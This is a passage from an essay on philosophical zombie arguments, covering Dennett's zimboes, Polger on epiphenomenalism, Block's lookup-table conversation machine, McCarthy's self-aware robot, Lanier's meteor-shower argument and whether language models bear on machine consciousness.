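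Dennett answers that the zimbo would say this too, and would believe-z it just as firmly. He had argued as early as 1978 that mental images give rise to many beliefs about them, and he now adds that every human belief about experience must have a counterpart in the zombie. The defender then has to explain how we know that we are not zimboes, although Dennett's reply does not show that we are wrong about our own experience. The knowledge cannot come from anything we say or think, because a zimbo would say or think-z the same things. The defender therefore has to claim that having an experience gives us direct evidence of it. Many philosophers claim this, but it is hard to see how they could persuade someone who doubts it.

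### The comparison with health

Dennett also thinks the demand for an adaptive advantage rests on a mistake. He illustrates the mistake by inventing "health inessentialism", the thesis that anything we need to be healthy to do, such as pole vaulting, swimming the English Channel or climbing Everest, could in principle be done by something that was not healthy at all. The purpose of health then seems mysterious only if you think of health as an extra part that someone could remove while the heart, lungs and muscles went on working perfectly. Dennett thinks consciousness is likewise a huge collection of abilities that arose for many different reasons, so there is no single advantage to look for.

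The comparison with health shows how a question about function can go wrong, but not that Flanagan and Polger's question goes wrong in this way. We already agree that a description of how well every part of your body works leaves out nothing about your health. The two sides disagree about whether a complete description of what the brain does would leave out anything about consciousness. Dennett says that *if* consciousness is a complex of informational capacities, we need not explain separately what it is for. That is fair, but an opponent can reject the condition.

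McDermott's comparison with money has the same weakness. He imagines a community that believes dollars have an intrinsic value beyond the way people treat them. Its members try to conceive of a world where everyone treats dollars just as before but the dollars lack this value, and they fail to notice that those dollars are worth just as much. We readily agree that they are mistaken because we already think a dollar's value depends entirely on how people treat it, but few people start out with such a view of pain.

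The parody has a further problem, because health inessentialism is true and harmless on one reading. A robot could swim the Channel without being healthy in the sense that an athlete is, and nobody would infer from this that health does nothing for human swimmers. The mystery arises only if we imagine taking health away from a human swimmer while leaving every part of the body in order. Conscious inessentialism is only the claim that a given activity could be done without consciousness, perhaps by something with different parts.

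Since Dennett cannot prove a priori that philosophers would give up zombies if they imagined them correctly, he challenges defenders of zombies to show, without underestimating what zombies can do, that conscious beings differ from them. He suggests checking that any proposed difference is not also a difference between zimboes and simpler zombies. Dread of pain, for example, fails this check, because zimboes dread-z pain and moth-like zombies do not. Until somebody meets the challenge, Dennett will go on comparing zombies to "epiphenomenal gremlins", imaginary creatures that have no effect on anything. He promises to "apologize handsomely" if anyone shows him why the comparison is unfair.

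The check is good for catching careless arguments. But as a test of whether zombies are possible, it favours Dennett, because a zimbo by definition has every capacity a defender could mention. The defender can then appeal only to experience itself, which Dennett will not accept without further argument.

### Would zombies make consciousness useless?

The comparison with gremlins suggests an objection that does not depend on zimboes. If a zombie can do everything we do, epiphenomenalism seems to follow, and the pain of a burn would play no part in making you pull your hand away or say that it hurts. If believing in zombies commits us to this, we have a good reason not to believe in them.

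Polger (2000), in *Zombies explained*, answered Dennett's challenge by arguing that there is no such commitment. He treats the dilemma about zimboes as the keystone of Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*. One side of the dilemma, as he takes it, is the claim that zombies would make consciousness epiphenomenal, which he thinks rests on a common mistake about the functions of things. Meehan (2001) explains the argument in *Dennett's Philosophy*, a review of the book that includes Polger's chapter. Something other than consciousness could play the part in zombies that consciousness plays in us. The zombies would then be unconscious functional duplicates, and consciousness would still have effects in us.

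Artificial hearts, which Flanagan and Polger mentioned in 1995, can pump a patient's blood, but that does not show that your own heart does nothing. Similarly, the possibility of a creature that avoids stoves without feeling pain does not show that pain has no part in making *you* avoid them.

This is correct, but it also counts against part of the 1995 paper. Flanagan and Polger had dismissed the idea that consciousness evolved because it helped us learn, since learning can happen without consciousness. If consciousness can have a function even when something else could do the same job, their objection does not rule that idea out.

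Polger's answer covers functional duplicates, whose parts can differ from ours, but it helps much less with physical duplicates. A particle-for-particle copy of you contains no substitute parts, just as an exact copy of your chest contains no mechanical pump. If physical causes are enough to move the copy's hand off the stove, they would seem to be enough to move yours, and consciousness would have no effect on the movement. Flanagan and Polger said in 1995 that even creatures with brains equivalent to ours might lack consciousness, but they added in a footnote that anyone who identifies mental states with brain states will deny this. Someone who wants to use Polger's answer has a strong reason to accept that identification. *Zombies and Epiphenomenalism* (Bailey 2009) examines four ways a believer in zombies might respond to the objection about physical duplicates and judges the two most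 common ones inadequate.

Danny Reviews' *Dennett Philosophy* adds that Polger sorted zombies and zimboes into kinds and claimed to have given a coherent definition that did not beg the question, which is what Dennett had asked for. Dennett replied to Polger and the other contributors in a sixty-page chapter at the end of the book, "With a Little Help From My Friends". The obvious rejoinder from his 1995 position is that if some process in the zimbo makes it dread stoves, describe its pain and wonder about it, just as consciousness does in us, then on his view that process is consciousness, built differently, and not a substitute for it. A mechanical heart is still a heart if a heart is anything that pumps blood. Polger needs consciousness to be defined by more than what it does, as a heart would be if it had to be made of flesh.

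Bailey (2006), in *Zombies, Epiphenomenalism, and Physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, accepts something close to this but argues that zombies support materialism, a conclusion neither Moody nor Dennett would have expected. In his view, they count against the theory that consciousness is a kind of computation and in favour of theories that root it in biology. This view would fit with Polger's answer. If a silicon duplicate could do everything we do and feel nothing, then feeling depends on what we are made of as well as on how we are organised. Consciousness could then be a biological process that does in us what the chips do in the duplicate. The modest answer to Flanagan and Polger's question would then be that evolution had living cells to work with, and that in brains like ours the processes that guide behaviour happen to be conscious. Dennett would still ask why anyone should think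 the silicon duplicate feels nothing.

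## Which kind of duplicate is meant? Güzeldere's distinctions and the case of machines

An argument that works for a silicon copy of a person's brain may fail for a robot that merely talks like a person. Güzeldere based his contribution to the symposium on such differences. He distinguished three kinds of zombie and on that basis called Moody's argument invalid.

Flanagan and Polger called Moody's argument valid but thought its premises false. Calling it invalid is a different charge, because an invalid argument fails even if all its premises are true. Both verdicts can be right if a word changes its meaning within the argument. For example, "Banks lend money, and the Thames has two banks, so the Thames has two things that lend money" looks valid but uses "bank" in two senses.

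The word "zombie" changes meaning in a similar way in Moody's paper. Moody first says that insentient beings could fit a "functional description of cognition", however complete. He then restates this, after "That is", as the possibility of a being that is "behaviourally indiscernible" from us. But the restatement claims less, because a being might behave as we do without sharing our internal organisation.

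Neither description is enough to support his conclusion about materialism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many physicalists accept that a merely behavioural or functional duplicate might lack experience. Even a physical duplicate without experience would threaten physicalism only if its behaviour had physical causes, as ours does.

The other participants also move between kinds of duplicate. Flanagan and Polger call two systems "functionally equivalent" if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but such systems are usually called only behavioural duplicates. Dennett starts from behavioural duplicates but later objects to people who imagine removing consciousness "while leaving all cognitive systems intact", which describes a functional duplicate.

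| Work | How the zombies match us at the start | What the argument adds |
|---|---|---|
| Moody | In behaviour | A conclusion about materialism, which requires physical duplicates |
| Flanagan and Polger | In behaviour | Zombies whose brains match ours too, unless mental states are brain states |
| Dennett | In behaviour | Inner reflection, which he infers from the behaviour |
| McDermott | In behaviour and internal function | The claim that such a zombie is simply a person |

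### A machine that looks up its answers

The most important of these moves is Dennett's inference that zombies who behave like us must be zimboes, since such behaviour depends on reflection in us. But something else might behave the same way without reflecting.

Ned Block had already argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave exactly alike in all actual and possible circumstances and still process information differently. He thought this difference mattered to whether their behaviour is intelligent.

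His imaginary machine holds a typed conversation with a judge for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length and kept the ones in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary person. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the reply that follows. When the judge answers, it searches again for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far.

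Suppose the judge asks what it was like to answer the last question. The machine might print, "A bit awkward, to be honest." It says this without examining any state of its own. If the judge then asks what it is like to think about the awkwardness, the machine will find a suitable line for that too. The machine could therefore pass the demanding Turing test that Dennett thought only a zimbo could pass.

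Nobody could build this machine. A keyboard with thirty keys allows about 10^1477 different strings of a thousand characters, and an hour's conversation is much longer than that. Even if only a tiny fraction of the strings made sense, they would far outnumber the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. But Block replied, in a passage quoted in Podchaser's *The mind as computer*, that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. Logical possibility is also enough to challenge Dennett, who says that his conclusion follows from the definition of a zombie.

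A longer list would answer the objection that the machine fails once the judge talks past sixty minutes. Since a human life is finite, some list would be long enough for a whole life. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, the machine does not behave as we do, so it is no counterexample to Dennett.

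Much depends here on what counts as behaviour. Block points out elsewhere that our ordinary descriptions of behaviour already assume a mind. The same movements we call throwing a ball might, with a different mental cause, be a dance to get ants off. If "telling the judge how it felt" counts as a behaviour, anything that does it must have had a feeling to report, or at least a feeling-z. To avoid assuming what Dennett wants to prove, we have to describe the behaviour as sounds, movements or typed characters, and Block's machine can produce those.

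So Dennett's inference fails logically, but it is still a good guide to any zombies that might actually evolve. No brain could hold the machine's list, and a creature that talked about itself all day would almost certainly have to keep track of its own states. Dennett can also deny that Block's machine has a mind. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists criticise behaviourism for ascribing mental properties to things that do not have them.

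Block's machine is also a problem for Flanagan and Polger. Conscious inessentialism is about *intelligent* activity, so if Block is right that his machine is not intelligent, its conversation is not an example of what they defend. A functional duplicate would be a much better example, because it would work out its answers as we do.

If zombies are functional duplicates by definition, they share our organisation and so must have states about their own states. Dennett no longer has to infer this. His complaint that Moody's zombies should not be puzzled by our talk of dreams still stands, and so does his account of why pain hurts, since these zombies would have the same conflicts between aims as we do.

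It does not follow that these zombies would be conscious. To show that they would be, Dennett needs functionalism or a separate argument that nothing is missing once the organisation is in place. McDermott offers such an argument when he says that the attempt to keep experience out of a functional duplicate "does not work".

In *Could Daniel Dennett Be a Zombie?*, the philosopher Mike Kearns complains that a zombie "just like us" originally meant one that behaved like us, but that by 2005 Dennett was describing zombies with the same neurological wiring as ours. Kearns holds that a brain like ours is sufficient for consciousness, so a zombie would need something else in its head, presumably a computer, and anyone who looked inside would see the difference. Kearns defends consciousness against Dennett, but they agree that a zombie with a human brain is impossible. Kearns thinks such a brain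 would have experience in the full sense, while Dennett thinks there is nothing for the zombie to lack.

### Flanagan and Polger on the Turing test

Flanagan and Polger discuss machines mainly to show that no test of performance can detect consciousness. As they describe the orthodox Turing test, if a person and a machine respond in the same way and we call the person intelligent, then to be consistent we must call the machine intelligent too. They reply on behalf of the critics that this may test intelligence but cannot test consciousness, because a zombie would pass.

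They then consider a stricter "Brainy-Turing-Test", which requires the candidate to match us in its nervous system as well as its behaviour. They think a candidate could pass this without being conscious. Such a creature would look at a red patch, say "red", and be in the same brain state as a person who sees red, but experience nothing. They concede in a footnote that someone who thinks seeing red *is* that brain state will disagree.

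They also think a candidate could fail the test and still be conscious. They write that it would be "chauvinistic" to insist on a human nervous system. Since artificial hearts and kidneys are possible, they see no reason why there couldn't be artificial brains, or biologically different ones, that do the same things as ours.

This allows for conscious machines but gives no reason to expect them. An artificial brain might do everything ours does to control speech and movement, but according to Flanagan and Polger's own thesis, such activity could occur without consciousness. Their comparison with hearts and kidneys shows only that we should not rule out an artificial brain because of its material unless we have reason to think the material matters.

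Their conclusion that even the stricter test cannot "reliably" detect consciousness also goes too far. Litmus paper is a reliable test for acid, although we can imagine a world in which acid leaves it blue. If the laws of nature tie certain brain states to certain experiences, a test for those brain states could be perfectly reliable in our world, even if we can conceive of zombies. But we would first have to find out which brain states these are, and we would have to rely on people's reports to do it.

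### What McCarthy's robot knows about itself

McCarthy approached the subject as an engineer, asking what a robot would have to know about itself to act intelligently rather than whether a machine could pass for conscious. He treated consciousness as a collection of interacting processes, and identified its contents with a part of memory that many of these processes use exclusively. The basic contents are propositions about the world, along with images, which include sounds and three-dimensional objects that the robot might know by touch.

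The robot also needs to know about its own mind. McCarthy lists seven abilities:

1. It keeps a journal of physical and intellectual events, so that it can refer to its past beliefs and actions.
2. It observes its own goals and forms sentences about them. A list of subgoals that it merely obeys is not enough.
3. It observes its intentions, and can then disregard possibilities that they make irrelevant.
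4. It observes how it arrived at its beliefs, so that it can revise them when new information comes in.
5. It can answer the question "Why do I believe this?", or "Why don't I?"
6. It can treat its whole mental state up to the present as an object and think about it.
7. It knows which goals it can achieve and what choices it has, which for McCarthy amounts to free will.

Here is an example of the fourth ability. A robot believes that the chemist's is closed because it believes that today is Sunday. When it learns that today is Monday, it should give up both beliefs, which it can do only if it has kept track of how one depended on the other. It can use the same record to explain why it had thought the shop was closed. Block's machine might give the same explanation, but only because those words come next in a stored conversation. We would have to look inside the two machines, rather than talk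 to them, to tell them apart.

McCarthy says these abilities together make up "a substantial fraction of human consciousness". They also make his robot something like a zimbo, since most of them involve states about its own states. But the robot need not duplicate a person in any sense. McCarthy thinks robots could work well with few or no human emotional qualities, and that we would have to add processes to make them imitate us. Without those processes, a robot would not lie awake over a burnt hand, and on Dennett's account of pain, much of the hurting would be missing.

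Flanagan and Polger could accept the whole list and say it describes only informational sensitivity. McCarthy's claim that a "pseudo-consciousness" would match ours in everything *observable* is a good answer to Moody, who thought that something observable would be missing, but it does not refute someone who thinks that only the experience itself would be missing.

### Lanier's meteor shower

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (1995), in *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, attacked the idea that a mind is a program. He uses "zombie" as a joke for people who deny that there is anything to experience beyond what a computer could have, and Dennett, he says, "is obviously a zombie". His argument, which he had tried out on a class at Dartmouth, goes roughly as follows:

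1. Suppose that replacing your neurons with silicon devices, and then with software, changes nothing fundamental about your mind.
2. It should not matter what kind of computer runs the software.
3. A program, in the form in which a computer runs it, is a string of numbers. Measurements of a meteor shower are also a string of numbers.
4. For any string of numbers there is some possible computer that would read it as a program equivalent to your brain.
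5. So the meteor shower has as good a claim to your mind as the software does.

Lanier rejects the objection that nothing happens until we build the computer, because switching it on or off makes no difference to the meteors and a program cannot detect whether anything is reading it. He also imagines software that runs your brain and surroundings while a disk records it all, and asks whether the disk would still be having your experiences after someone took it out of the computer.

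The argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a string of numbers is enough for a mind. Functionalists usually require more of a functional duplicate. Its parts must affect one another as ours do, and it must be true that it *would* have responded differently if its circumstances had been different. You turn round if someone shouts your name, but shouting has no effect on Lanier's meteors or on the recording on the disk. Even Block's machine does better, since it has an answer stored for whatever the judge might have typed.

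Lanier anticipates part of this reply. He notes that meteors do affect one another through gravity, so a search could turn up a computer that reads their motions as the changing states of many minds. To the objection that a real computer does not have to know in advance what it will do, he answers that this credits deterministic machines with "a mystical kind of free will". But there is nothing mystical in saying that a thermostat, which is deterministic, would have turned the heating on if the room had been colder.

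Lanier has a better point about who decides what counts as a computer. Physics can explain everything a computer does without mentioning computation, and he argues that an alien looking for computers could find them wherever it looked. He suspects that even a rule such as choosing the simplest machine that explains an object's behavior would need human guidance at some point, for instance in deciding where the object begins and ends. If he is right, there may be no fact about which programs a thing is running, and it would be strange for consciousness to depend on that. This counts against identifying minds with programs, but it does not show that a machine made of real, interacting parts could not be conscious.

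### What zombies show about machines

If zombies are conceivable, a machine's performance does not prove that it is conscious, but it does not follow that the machine lacks consciousness. A zombie twin of your neighbour who says everything she says may be conceivable, but that gives you no reason to think that your neighbour is a zombie. Flanagan and Polger blur this distinction when they credit artificial intelligence researchers with "creating zombies in our midst". The machines of 1995 very probably had no experience, but the zombie argument does not show this.

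*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), a paper on AI, distinguishes physical duplicates of humans from functional duplicates made of something else, such as silicon. A functionalist must say that the silicon duplicate is conscious. The paper starts from idealism, the view that consciousness is more fundamental than matter, and argues that the silicon duplicate would not be conscious because it would lack the self-maintaining boundary of a living thing.

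That conclusion depends on a theory of what makes something a conscious subject, and the possibility of zombies does not provide one. The paper also shifts from discussing a machine that matches us in function to discussing one that can replicate our "functional output". Block's machine could replicate that output without working anything out.

Present AI systems are not functional duplicates of people. A language model can talk about its feelings much as a person would, but it is not organised internally like a human brain, so even a functionalist need not conclude that it is conscious. Its fluency also does not count against Moody's argument. He had conceded that zombies who grew up among us could pick up our talk about consciousness. Flanagan and Polger illustrated this with a much improved version of the early neural network NETtalk that learned words like "believe" and "dream" from the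 people around it. Language models learn such words from human writing, so they do not show whether a community without experience could have invented them.
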